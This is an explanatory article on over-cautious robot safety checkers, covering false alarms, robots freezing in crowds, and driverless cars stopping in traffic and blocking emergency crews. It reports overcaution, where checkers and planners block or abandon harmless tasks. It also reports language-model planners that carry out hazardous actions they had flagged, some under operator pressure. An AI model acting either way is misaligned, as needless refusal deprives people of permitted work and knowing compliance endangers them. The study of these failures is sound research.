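# The costs of over-cautious robots: freezing, excessive help requests and unreliable human answers

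## What does it mean for a robot's safety checker to be pessimistic?

A safety checker is the part of a robot's software that approves a proposed action, blocks it or refers it to a person before the robot carries it out. Sensors leave doubt about whether a hazard is present. A dark shape on the floor may be a cable or a shadow, and a clear liquid may be water or bleach. A checker is pessimistic when it treats a possible hazard as real until something shows it is absent. Engineers apply versions of this policy to mobile robots in crowds, driverless cars and, more recently, household and laboratory robots that take their plans from a language model.

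A pessimistic safety checker prevents accidents, but if it treats every doubt as a danger, the robot may stand still or ask people more questions than they can answer carefully. How serious these problems are depends largely on how often the checker raises false alarms.

### Watering a plant

Suppose a person asks a household robot to water the plant on the windowsill, and a power strip lies directly below the pot. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) use this scene in *EMBGuard* to show where physical risk comes from. Pouring water above the strip is dangerous, although the strip by itself is not, and neither is moving it away. A checker therefore has to judge the action and the scene together.

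The request passes through several pieces of software before the robot moves. A planner, usually a large language model that also accepts images, turns the request into steps: pick up the watering can, go to the windowsill, pour. A perception system turns the camera images into a list of objects with positions and confidence scores. It might report a plant pot at 0.97 but a power strip at only 0.40, because a curtain hides half of it. The checker then receives the proposed step, along with this list or the camera image itself, and approves or rejects the step.

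Safety checkers reach their decisions in different ways. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes RoboGuard, which uses one call to a language model to turn safety rules into formal logic for the current scene, and then tests the plan against that logic. Choi and colleagues trained a model that takes an image and a proposed action and returns a verdict with a description of the hazard. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for two barriers separate from the planner. A "decision gate" screens whole plans, and an "action gate" adjusts the motor commands so that the robot keeps its distance from people and objects.

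When the checker finds nothing wrong, the robot proceeds. When the checker is uncertain, the robot can still proceed, stop, or ask a person whether the object under the plant is a power strip. It can also react more mildly. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) lists slowing down, replanning and gathering more sensor data alongside stopping and handing over to a human.

For the plant, the best reaction is to replan so that the robot moves the strip before pouring. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on this task in simulation. All five watered the plant safely in every run when the grasp was easy and no strip was nearby, but with the strip in place, the share of safe completions ranged from 0% to 73%. These were older models, such as GPT-4o, but the result shows why a checker that sends a plan back cannot rely on getting a good one.

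### One threshold, two kinds of error

A false alarm is a harmless situation that the checker treats as hazardous, for instance when it mistakes a black shoebox lid for a power strip. A miss is a real hazard that the checker treats as harmless. The two are linked because many checkers reduce their judgment to a single number and compare it with a threshold.

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety layer for robots that run on commercial AI models. A fast model gives each proposal a safety score *s* between 0 and 1, and the proposal goes ahead only if *s* is greater than a threshold τ. The safety layer applies this rule to the task as a whole, to each action, and again just before critical operations such as opening the gripper or pouring. Each of these three checks has its own τ.

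Suppose harmless pours score between 0.6 and 1, and dangerous ones between 0 and 0.7. At τ = 0.5, some dangerous pours get through. At τ = 0.7, none do, but the checker also blocks every harmless pour that scored between 0.6 and 0.7. No threshold removes both errors because the two ranges overlap, and shrinking the overlap requires a better checker. A pessimistic designer picks the higher threshold and accepts the false alarms.

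*HomeGuard* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with tests of checkers on 512 household images with a hazard and 272 without. The three systems below all build on the same vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

| System | Hazards detected | Harmless scenes flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model alone | 68% | 33% |
| The model with ThinkSafe, a prompt-based safeguard | 44% | 15% |
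| The model after HomeGuard training | 91% | 13% |

ThinkSafe halved the false alarms but lost a third of the detections, much as making the model less sensitive would. HomeGuard training improved both figures. It teaches the model to locate the objects the robot will handle, then nearby objects that could interfere, before judging the risk. Lu and colleagues attribute both missed hazards and false alarms to clutter, because among many irrelevant objects a model may overlook the metal cutlery on a plate, or flag any microwave as dangerous regardless of what is inside. The gain was smaller on two outside benchmarks, where the trained model flagged 25% and 31% of harmless scenes.

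A threshold is also only as reliable as the confidence scores it is applied to. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the system is right. Of all the objects that a detector labels "power strip" with confidence 0.40, for example, about 40% should be power strips. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, notes that the raw confidence scores of machine-learning models are not reliably calibrated, and Kim and colleagues report the same of vision-language models in unfamiliar conditions. Scores that overstate safety let the robot take risks that its designer believed the threshold had excluded, while scores that understate it make the robot stop for no reason. One remedy is conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns such scores into sets of answers with a chosen error rate.

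### The case for pessimism

A miss may injure someone, while a stop usually wastes time. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, *M* the harm from a miss and *S* the harm from a stop. Going ahead does *pM* harm on average and stopping does *S*, so the robot should stop whenever *p* is greater than *S*/*M*. If a miss is a thousand times as bad as a stop, the robot should stop at any probability above 0.1%, so it would be reckless to stop only when a hazard is likely.

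Recent tests also show that planners need checking. Zhu and colleagues ran six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on hazardous robot tasks and found harm rates between 9% and 77%. Their definition of harm includes near misses, such as carrying a knife over a person's hand. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models harmless-sounding instructions in a simulated laboratory and kitchen, in scenes with a hidden hazard. If a model declined, an operator pressed it to comply. The models carried out the dangerous action in 14% of cases when they answered as a chatbot, and in 47% when they controlled a robot arm. On the arm, the three models with downloadable weights did so in 80% to 90% of cases, and the two GPT models in 10% or less. In 73% of all unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the hazard before it acted.

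A separate check can use that knowledge. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a cheap robot arm and gave it harmful instructions such as "put the knife in the toy basket". The model attempted the task in all 15 trials and completed it in four. When Grover showed the same model the opening camera images and asked whether it would carry out each instruction, it declined all 15 harmful instructions and accepted all 15 harmless ones. LEASH reduced harm for all six planners while largely preserving their ability to finish tasks.

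So caution can have little downside, at least in small tests, but there are already signs that this isn't always true. Alt found some over-caution on harmless tasks among the safest models. Zhu and colleagues saw some models become too cautious around real people but proceed smoothly in similar simulated scenes.

### Many objects, many chances of a false alarm

Even a 5% false-alarm rate per object can make false alarms likely when a robot checks many objects. Suppose a kitchen contains 40 harmless objects, and the checker wrongly flags each with probability 5%, independently of the others. The chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%, and on average it flags two. At a rate of 0.1% per object, the chance of at least one false alarm falls to about 4%.

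Repeated checks add up in the same way. In early trials of LEASH, a single task required ten or more calls to the safety gates. If each call had a 5% false-alarm rate and errors were independent, ten calls would interrupt about 40% of harmless tasks. Kim and colleagues describe a related problem in which each gate applies its own strictest standard, and the combined caution may lead the robot to reject workable plans.

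Small experiments give little information about rates this low. Grover found no false alarms in 15 trials, but his 95% interval includes true rates as high as 20%. A checker that wrongly stopped 5% of harmless instructions would pass the same test without a false alarm 46% of the time. An experimenter would need about 3,000 harmless trials in a row without an alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

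The assumption of independence matters because real errors often share a cause, such as glare on the lens or a model that flags every microwave. In the extreme case, all 40 objects trigger false alarms together or not at all. The average is still two false alarms per kitchen, but they all occur in the 5% of kitchens where the robot faces 40 at once. Correlated errors are also harder to fix by looking again. Requiring two camera frames to agree cuts a 5% false-alarm rate to 0.25% if errors in the two frames are independent, but the rate stays near 5% if glare spoils both.

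Correlated errors also weaken protection against misses. Two independent checkers that each miss 1% of hazards would both miss the same hazard about once in 10,000, but if they share a blind spot, that can rise to once in 100. Kim and colleagues warn that this may happen even with models from different companies, which can share training data and design choices. A checker and the planner it checks can overlap in the same way.

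### Rare hazards and mostly false alarms

Even a good checker produces mostly false alarms if real hazards are rare. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) describes this problem in cars. Because collisions are so infrequent, the probability that one is coming when the alarm sounds can be quite low, even if the alarm is sensitive and has a low false-alarm rate.

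Suppose that 1 scene in 1,000 contains a hazard, and that a robot's safety checker detects 99% of hazards but wrongly flags 5% of harmless scenes. Among 100,000 scenes, the checker catches 99 of the 100 hazards and flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless scenes. Only about 1 in 51 of its 5,094 alarms is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

Benchmarks tend to hide how many alarms would be false in practice, because their designers fill them with hazards. In the HomeGuard test, where about two thirds of the images are hazardous, Gemini 3 Pro detected 87% of hazards and flagged 25% of harmless scenes, so about 87% of its alarms were real. With the same two rates and 1 hazard in 1,000 scenes, only about 1 alarm in 290 would be real. The model would probably do better than that in an ordinary home, since many of the harmless test images are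 near copies of dangerous ones, with a ceramic bowl in the microwave in place of a metal one. Choi and colleagues measured the effect more directly by running checkers on step-by-step household plans. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, caught 88% of the dangerous steps, but only 22% of its alarms were correct. On a separate set of real photographs, it flagged 83% of the harmless scenes.

Pessimism can still be justified. In the worked example, the probability of a real hazard rises from 0.1% to about 2% after an alarm. If an injury is a thousand times as bad as a stop, the robot should still stop at every alarm. It will stop needlessly about 50 times for each hazard it avoids, which is worthwhile only if those stops really do little harm.

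Extra caution can keep a robot from finishing its work. When Zhang and colleagues added safety instructions to GPT-4o's prompt on four tasks, the share of runs that ended in a safe state rose from 66% to 73%, but the share that also finished the task fell from 59% to 21%. This does not always happen, since similar instructions raised a smaller model's safe completions from 19% to 47%. Stopping can also cause harm. Kim and colleagues imagine a robot that freezes while holding a hot pan as a child walks toward it. If the robot asks a person instead of stopping, it takes up that person's attention, and someone who has answered 50 pointless questions may not look closely at the next one. Anyone who learns that the robot stops when it is unsure can also make it unsure on purpose.

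## Why do cautious robots freeze in crowded or cluttered places?

For a mobile robot crossing a busy room, every person nearby is a possible hazard. When the scene becomes too complex for the robot's planner, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours, although a safe path usually exists. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes this as the freezing robot problem.

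Trautman and Krause argued that robots freeze in crowds because their planners don't account for how people and robots make room for each other. Many engineers tried to solve the problem by better predicting where people would walk, but Trautman and Krause argued that poor predictions have little to do with it. A household robot can freeze in a similar way without a crowd if its safety checker rejects every step that would advance the task.

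### How the free space disappears

*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes how a crowd planner works. About ten times a second, the planner measures where people are, predicts where each of them will walk, and looks for the path with the lowest expected score, which combines the path's length with penalties for collisions. The robot follows only the start of that path before the planner begins again with new measurements.

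A simple planner predicts each person's movement separately, assuming that they keep walking at the same speed and in the same direction, with some random variation. New measurements correct its estimate of where a person is now, but it has no measurements of future positions, so its uncertainty grows the further ahead it predicts.

Suppose a tracking system estimates a person's position and velocity with standard deviations of 0.1 m and 0.3 m/s in each direction. After *t* seconds, the standard deviation of the person's predicted position in each direction is √(0.1² + (0.3*t*)²) metres, even if they walk at a constant velocity. A disc that contains the person with 95% probability has a radius about 2.45 times that.

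| Seconds ahead | Radius of the 95% disc | Area of the disc |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 m | 1.9 m² |
| 3 | 2.2 m | 15 m² |
| 5 | 3.7 m | 43 m² |

Trautman later tested a robot in an area of about 20 m². The robot had to travel 6 m at no more than 0.3 m/s, which takes at least 20 seconds. Three seconds ahead, the disc for a single person would already be three quarters as large as the area. With several people in the room, the discs overlap until every path to the goal runs through at least one of them.

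One of the planners in those tests applies a safety checker's threshold rule to movement. It considers several speeds between 0 and 0.3 m/s and discards any at which the probability of a collision is above 0.3. If it discards them all, it selects 0 m/s and the robot stops.

### Why perfect predictions are not enough

To reduce the robot's uncertainty about where people will go, some researchers built more detailed models of how people walk. Others kept the predicted uncertainty at a low fixed value, reasoning that the robot would replan before the error mattered. Trautman accepts that these methods work in sparse crowds but argues that they must fail in dense ones, because growing uncertainty is not the whole problem.

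His argument starts from the expected cost of a robot path *r*:

J(*r*) = ∫ c(*r*, *f*) p(*f* | *z*) d*f*

Here *f* stands for the future paths of all the people, *z* for the measurements so far, and c for the cost of path *r* if people follow *f*. Suppose the planner's predictions are perfect. All the probability then falls on one set of paths *f*\*, and the cost becomes c(*r*, *f*\*). Each additional person takes up more of the floor, so the best remaining path becomes longer or passes closer to people. In a dense enough crowd, no acceptable path remains.

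Uncertainty about the future cannot improve a robot's path on average, because the robot must choose one path for all possible futures instead of the best path for each.

When people walk side by side towards a robot and the gaps between them are narrower than the robot, a planner with otherwise perfect predictions sends it around the whole row, because it treats everyone's path as fixed, whatever the robot does. If the robot kept going, two of the people would probably step apart. In one of Trautman's trials, the robot took a wide detour to make way for people and hit a wall, while the people were passing between each other in the middle of the room.

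The argument does not establish how dense a crowd must be before the problem appears. That threshold depends on the room, the robot and the people, so researchers have to measure it in experiments.

### A joint model of the robot and the people

People get through crowds because they adjust to each other. In overhead footage that Trautman analysed, pedestrians walking shoulder to shoulder moved apart as someone approached from the other direction. He considered two ways to build this behaviour into a planner.

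Trautman treated the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicted everyone's paths together, so neither the robot nor the people had priority. He rejected the alternative of predicting how people will respond to each path the robot might take, because the model would have everyone give way to the robot, making the robot pushy and potentially dangerous.

The resulting model, called interacting Gaussian processes, has two parts. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, and here it describes the smooth paths that one person might take. The model begins with a separate distribution for each person and for the robot, and multiplies them by an interaction term ψ:

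p(*r*, *f* | *z*) = (1/Z) · ψ(*r*, *f*) · p(*r* | *z*) · p(*f*₁ | *z*₁) · … · p(*f*ₙ | *z*ₙ)

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The term ψ is itself a product, with one factor for every pair in the crowd at every moment. For a pair at distance *d*, the factor is

1 − α exp(−*d*² / 2*h*²)

The parameter *h* sets the safety margin, which Trautman based on how close pedestrians come when they pass each other. The strength α lies between 0.9 and 0.99. At α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if two paths meet, about 0.40 at distance *h*, and 0.99 at distance 3*h*. If a pair stays at distance *h* for ten time steps, the factors multiply to about 0.0001. The model therefore makes joint futures with near collisions very unlikely, while futures in which both sides swerve a little remain plausible.

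The planner looks for the most probable joint future and moves the robot along its path in that future. In practice, it draws many sample paths from the separate distributions and weights each combination by ψ. A later version also learns where people tend to go, such as the pizza counter or the soda fountain, and allows for several possible destinations.

Trautman first tried the joint model on overhead recordings of pedestrians at a university doorway in Zurich. He gave each planner the same start and goal as a pedestrian who had walked through a dense crowd. Over ten runs, the paths based on separate predictions were about 9% longer on average than those from the joint model, which were slightly shorter than the pedestrians' own. But the people in the recordings had made room for a human walker and could not react to a robot. The test therefore showed that the joint model predicts that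 people will make room, but not whether they would do so for a robot.

In *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Vemula, Muelling and Oh (2017) argue that interaction terms hand-written as functions of distance capture only simple interactions and fail to generalise to complex crowds. Their model learns the joint behaviour from data instead.

### The cafeteria trials

The main evidence for the joint model comes from 488 runs at lunchtime in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2015) reports the runs, which the team first presented in a 2013 conference paper of the same title. A wheeled robot had to travel 6 m between a buffet, a pizza station and a soda fountain while between 5 and 30 people collected their food. Signs at the doors warned customers about the robot, but nobody told them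 how to behave. Overhead cameras tracked people, and each planner received data on the five who were most likely to collide with the robot.

An operator walked within a few metres of the robot and stopped it if it came within 1 m of a person or wall and neither side seemed to be avoiding a collision. The researchers counted each such stop as an unsafe run. They compared two versions of the joint model, one with learned destinations and one without, to a "noncooperative" planner that used separate predictions. The noncooperative planner also used the learned destinations, so it predicted individuals in more detail than the simpler joint model did.

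| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs, adjusted for crowd density |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate predictions | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Joint model | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Joint model with learned destinations | 108 | 19% | 32% |

In the unadjusted figures, the best joint model appears more than three times as safe as the noncooperative planner. However, a larger share of the noncooperative runs took place when the room was full. The last column adjusts for this by applying the published results at each crowd density to the noncooperative planner's mix of crowds. This reduces the joint model's advantage to about a factor of two, which is still substantial.

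The benefit also depends on density. At about 0.3 people per square metre and above, the noncooperative planner was unsafe in more than half of its runs. The joint model with destinations was unsafe in fewer than 30% of its runs at densities up to about 0.65. Above 0.8, where people stood nearly shoulder to shoulder, all the planners consistently failed, and human drivers found it extremely difficult to steer the robot by remote control. The conference paper describes the best planner as comparable with human drivers at densities close to 1 person per square metre, while the journal article gives nearly 0.8. Both comparisons are hard to reconcile with the safety results at the top of the range. The speed comparison includes only completed runs, not those the operator had to stop.

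The trials showed two kinds of freezing. The noncooperative planner tended to send the robot along the walls to avoid the crowd, which it could not steer precisely enough to do safely. The planner that only adjusted the robot's speed had no unsafe runs in 80 attempts, but it made no progress through crowds averaging more than 0.55 people per square metre. In practice, the robot waited for the room to empty.

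These results have some weaknesses. Trautman developed the joint model and was also the operator who decided when to stop the robot, so he knew which planner was running. His presence may have affected how people moved. The researchers tried to keep conditions the same for every planner. They did not test the approach in other buildings or with other robots.

### Turning away before the robot gets stuck

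A robot can also avoid freezing by staying out of places where it might get trapped. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to do this in crowds of up to 1 person per square metre, without relying on people to make way. The method tracks nearby pedestrians with a depth camera on the robot and picks out those moving closer to the robot's path. It then predicts where they will be a short time later and draws the smallest convex shape that contains all of those positions. If the robot is about to enter this "potential freezing zone", the method turns it away by a small angle, preferably so that it passes behind the nearest person.

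Frozone treats even the gaps between these people as unsafe, so it marks more of that part of the room as unsafe than an ordinary planner would. This can still prevent freezing because the robot reacts while it has space to turn.

Sathyamoorthy and colleagues counted a robot as frozen if it remained stuck or swung back and forth for more than 10 seconds. In simulations, their method, Frozone, reduced the rate of freezing by more than 80% compared with earlier methods. In the hardest case, a pedestrian started 3 m away, walked straight towards the robot and stopped in front of it. The robot froze with all three earlier methods, including two that used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). But these measurements involved only one pedestrian, so they provide little evidence about crowds. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that Frozone cannot eliminate freezing without human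 cooperation, and in denser crowds it hands control to a learned policy.

Learned policies can pick up cooperative behaviour without an explicit interaction term. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes one that accounts for coordination between the robot and people, and helps the robot recover when a crowd blocks its view of the landmarks it uses to locate itself. The policy outperformed earlier methods in simulated and real environments. But Samavi, Lem and colleagues (2025) point out in *SICNav-Diffusion* that it is difficult to establish how safe such policies are.

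### Conformal regions around moving people

Conformal prediction can set the size of the discs from data. An engineer runs the predictor on recorded pedestrians and measures how far each person ended up from the predicted position, for example two seconds ahead. With 99 recorded errors and a target error rate ε of 5%, the radius is the 95th smallest error. A disc of this size around the next prediction will contain the person at least 95% of the time if the new situation resembles the recorded ones. This holds even if the predictor is inaccurate, but the discs will be larger.

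A planner must be more cautious to cover a whole crowd than to cover one person. If it considers 5 people at 10 future moments, it needs 50 discs, one for each person at each moment. To keep the chance that anyone falls outside a disc below 5%, it can allow each disc an error rate of 0.1%. This requires at least 999 recordings, and the discs may become very large. A less wasteful method records the largest error in each scene and uses those errors to calibrate a single radius for all 50 discs.

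These regions represent uncertainty more accurately, but they do not remove the cause of freezing. A planner that predicts people separately and has to avoid every disc can still freeze, and Trautman showed that the discs can block the way even with zero uncertainty. Samavi and colleagues similarly criticize an earlier conformal planner for using a single predicted path for each person and not modeling interactions during planning. The guarantee is also less secure near a robot if the recordings show people walking without one, because the errors may be different once people start to dodge it.

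Samavi and colleagues built a system that uses a learned model to predict several possible futures for everyone in the scene, then adjusts these predictions while it plans the robot's movement. A mathematical rule changes each person's predicted velocity to the nearest one that avoids a collision with the robot or other people. The planner can therefore select a future in which a person goes left and the robot goes right. They tested the system in 240 laboratory runs and over more than 8 km outdoors.

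This system guarantees that the robot will not collide with people if they move as the adjusted predictions describe. Real people may behave differently, so safety still depends on whether they avoid the robot roughly as the rule predicts.

### What happens if people do not make way?

Trautman's model starts with the expectation that people will cooperate, but new measurements can override it. If someone keeps walking straight at the robot, the evidence against cooperation grows until the planner sends the robot around them. He reports that this happened in the cafeteria. The robot was slow, however, and could stop from full speed in about half a second, travelling at most 15 cm. A faster or heavier robot would have to recognise an uncooperative person much earlier.

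People also have to notice the robot before they can make room for it. The first version in the cafeteria was low and narrow, and customers hardly saw it once there were more than 0.3 people per square metre. So the researchers gave it roughly the volume of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. People can still block a visible robot on purpose. One customer kept stepping in front of it as it turned to look for a clear path, which was a harmless version of an attack that causes freezing.

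Simulations can give a misleading picture of cooperation. *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023) cites an earlier finding about a common crowd simulator in which everyone follows a collision-avoidance rule. An agent that did not try to avoid anyone was safer there than agents that followed the rule, because the simulated people gave way so readily. A robot may therefore perform well in such a crowd only because everyone else gets out of its way.

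Poddar and colleagues tested a real robot in a space of 3.6 by 4.5 m. In some trials, the robot met three people who walked naturally. In others, it met one person who either walked straight ahead without trying to avoid it or suddenly turned back. The researchers used the same planner with different predictors. One assumed constant velocity, while another, a neural network called S-GAN, generated 20 possible joint futures for the people and the robot.

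S-GAN was more accurate in all three situations. Its average error was 34% lower with cooperative people, 17% lower with the person who did not yield, and 25% lower with the person who turned back. But neither the robot's travel time nor its distance from people showed a statistically significant improvement. The robot often stayed farther from the unyielding person when it used S-GAN, but not consistently.

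This result supports the view that accurate prediction alone is not enough, but it also raises doubts about joint prediction as a remedy, because S-GAN predicted the robot and the people together. Poddar and colleagues suggest that the planner sometimes moved the robot off the path S-GAN had predicted for it, which would have made the predictions for the people less reliable. Trautman's planner avoids this mismatch because it takes the robot's movement directly from the joint prediction. The experiment was also small, with 10 or 20 trials per predictor in each situation, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

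### Better predictions can make a robot slower

Aslam, Derajic and colleagues (2025) found clearer differences in a test with a delivery robot. In *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction*, they compared a learned predictor with the constant-velocity assumption in ten scenes with one to three pedestrians. The learned predictor reduced the average prediction error by 73% with one pedestrian, 25% with two and 40% with three.

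| Pedestrians | Closest distance, learned | Closest distance, constant velocity | Travel time, learned | Travel time, constant velocity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 m | 0.31 m | 14.8 s | 18.8 s |
| 2 | 0.30 m | 0.22 m | 24.8 s | 19.8 s |
| 3 | 0.26 m | 0.19 m | 21.2 s | 18.7 s |

With one pedestrian, the robot was faster and stayed further from the person. With more pedestrians it still kept a greater distance, but it took 26% longer with two and 14% longer with three. Aslam and colleagues attribute the extra time to broader, more cautious predictions in busier scenes. The predictor used only pedestrians' past positions, and the planner had to keep the robot out of a circle around each predicted position. The robot therefore could not plan on people making room for it, which fits Trautman's explanation of why more accurate predictions may not save time.

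The experiment did not include a joint model, so it cannot confirm that explanation. The researchers also ran each predictor only once per scene, with three or four scenes for each number of pedestrians, so one awkward encounter could have changed the averages considerably.

The experiments support a joint model most strongly in moderately dense crowds. In sparse crowds, a robot can usually find a path without help, and in the densest ones even human drivers struggle. The evidence for improving prediction alone is weaker. Better predictions sometimes keep the robot farther from people, but they do not reliably help it reach its goal.

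### When a household robot has no permitted action

A household robot that takes its plans from a language model can freeze even in a kitchen with no people in it. Its safety checker works like a collision test, and the steps it permits are like free space. Each object that might be dangerous removes some of those steps.

Suppose the robot has to water the plant from the earlier example, but cannot tell whether the half-hidden object below it is a power strip. The checker blocks pouring because the object may be electrical. The planner then proposes moving the object, but the checker blocks this too because the robot is not allowed to handle unidentified electrical equipment. If the checker also rejects pulling back the curtain, because the curtain might drag the object off the shelf, the robot has no permitted way to continue or to find out what the object is. Each decision may be reasonable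 on its own, but together they prevent the robot from doing a harmless task.

Alternative plans help only if they fail for different reasons. If the checker has a 40% chance of wrongly blocking each of four plans, and its errors are independent, it blocks all four in about 3% of cases. If all four plans depend on the same ambiguous object, it may block them all in 40% of cases, and asking the language model for another plan is then unlikely to help. False alarms also accumulate over a long task, but a single persistent one is enough to freeze the robot in this way.

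A checker can also make the crowd planner's mistake of treating the surroundings as fixed. A plan to move a power strip and then water the plant is safe, because the first step removes the hazard. But if the checker compares both steps with the original camera image, it will reject the plan for pouring water above a power strip. It needs to predict the scene after the strip has moved, just as a crowd planner needs to predict how people will respond to the robot.

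Waiting is more likely to help a robot stuck in a crowd than one stuck in clutter. People usually move on, so a robot in a cafeteria may get through once lunch is over. But a half-hidden power strip stays where it is, so the household robot will remain stuck until it gets a better view, receives an answer from a person or finds a plan that avoids the object.

### Refused and abandoned tasks

Tests of household robots need separate scores for hazardous and harmless tasks to reveal this problem. A robot that refused every task would score perfectly on the hazardous ones, just as the cafeteria planner that hardly moved had no unsafe runs. For harmless tasks, it also matters whether the robot refuses at the start or gives up partway.

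The false-alarm rates reported earlier suggest that the losses could vary widely. In scenes like those tested, a robot that refused every task its checker flagged would lose about one harmless task in eight with the checker that Lu and colleagues trained, and five in six with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Choi and colleagues tested. In Grover's small test, GPT-6 Astra declined no harmless instructions.

None of these figures directly measures how often a robot would fail to finish a harmless job. Grover's result comes from questions about whether the model would carry out an instruction, and the other two come from judgments of scenes. Those judgments don't settle whether the robot refuses, because the planner may find another way to do the task after a scene is flagged, and the checker can block a later step even if the scene wasn't flagged.

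Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring this because they recorded both safety and task completion. When they gave GPT-4o the extra safety instructions, the share of runs that ended safely but left the task unfinished rose from 7% to 52%. The tasks contained avoidable hazards, so these runs were missed chances to do a job safely rather than refusals of entirely harmless jobs. Both figures also combine deliberate refusals with plans that failed for other reasons.

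## Is a stopped robot a safe robot?

Zhang and colleagues could count an abandoned task as a safe ending because a robot standing still in a simulated kitchen is in nobody's way. On a road, a vehicle that stops out of caution can become a hazard, because other drivers may run into it or it may block an ambulance.

### The minimal risk condition

A driverless car performs a "minimal risk manoeuvre" when it cannot continue its trip, for instance because a sensor has failed or the rain is heavier than its designers allowed for. The manoeuvre should end in a "minimal risk condition". BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, describes this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision. How and where the vehicle stops depends on the vehicle and the fault. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might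 move to the hard shoulder, brake gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow shuttle in a town might stop at once if its front laser scanner (lidar) is damaged.

A "minimal risk" stop need not carry the lowest possible risk. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the industry document behind the term only describes a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash, and that it excludes safety from its scope. ISO's standard *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets minimum requirements for the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop within the lane, either of which can leave the car in traffic. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a vehicle that stops without analysing its surroundings has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to stop somewhere safe.

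Restarting an automated vehicle is harder than stopping it. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) reviewed the rules and found little detail on how a stranded vehicle should get back into traffic or off the road. European law lets a fully automated vehicle leave the minimal risk condition only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause has gone. The ISO standard always requires a person to be involved in this step. A car may therefore stop within seconds and then wait much longer for help.

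### Stopping indoors, in the air and in traffic

A slow indoor robot can usually stop safely because people can walk around it. Once stopped, it does harm mainly when it blocks something important, such as a doorway during a fire.

If a robot arm without brakes is holding a heavy box and an emergency stop cuts power to its motors, the box falls. If the arm locks in place while it is pressing on someone's hand, it keeps pressing. The safe reaction may be to keep moving, such as by lowering the box or easing off the hand.

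A rotor drone falls if its rotors stop turning. It can hover while it waits for instructions, but only until its battery runs low, so it needs somewhere clear to land.

A car stopped in a traffic lane depends on other drivers to notice it. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 110 m to stop from 110 km/h, but only about 25 m from 40 km/h. Kröger and Brettin therefore treat a motorway lane as a much worse place to stop than a city street, where drivers also expect stationary cars. The hard shoulder is usually the least risky place to stop.

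Kröger and Brettin would have a remote operator try to move a stopped car out of a motorway lane, but this can go wrong too. The connection may drop halfway, the fault may make the car swerve into the next lane, or other drivers may not expect a stationary car to start moving. Once the car is on the shoulder, staying there may be safer than rejoining fast traffic, even if the car works again. These are judgments rather than measurements. Kröger and Brettin also acknowledge that an operator may have to choose between two unacceptable options, and suggest that a car should not drive where the only stop available to it would be too dangerous.

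### Blocked ambulances and fire stations

On 8 July 2026, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about interference with emergency crews. NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" over several months. It had documented vehicles that blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters, drove into active emergency scenes, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency said it would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear the developers' solutions. The letter names no company and gives no number of incidents. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* noted that the regulator had not opened a safety investigation, though it often does for similar concerns.

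In roughly the first nine months of 2023, the San Francisco Fire Department logged about 50 incidents in which driverless cars interfered with emergency crews or blocked access to fire stations, according to a letter described in *Bay Area Lawmakers Want Cruise and Waymo To Turn Over Safety Data* (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2023). *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) cites 2023 reports from the city's transport agency that robotaxis repeatedly made unplanned stops in travel lanes, blocking buses and streetcars.

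San Francisco officials told CNN that police officers frequently have to help with stalled robotaxis (SFist, 2026). After a blackout in December 2025, more than 60 cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stood on the streets until someone moved them, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* (2026). Futurism reported that a city supervisor objected at a March 2026 hearing that first responders "should not be AAA roadside assistance" (AAA is the American motoring club).

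Austin had documented 230 issues with self-driving cars by March 2026, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Fox 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles* describes two videos from the response to a mass shooting that month. In one, a Waymo stopped in the middle of the street blocked an ambulance. In the other, a Waymo froze because of all the people on foot, much like the robots in crowds described earlier. An emergency official said crews resolved the blockage quickly and without a significant effect on patient care, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026).

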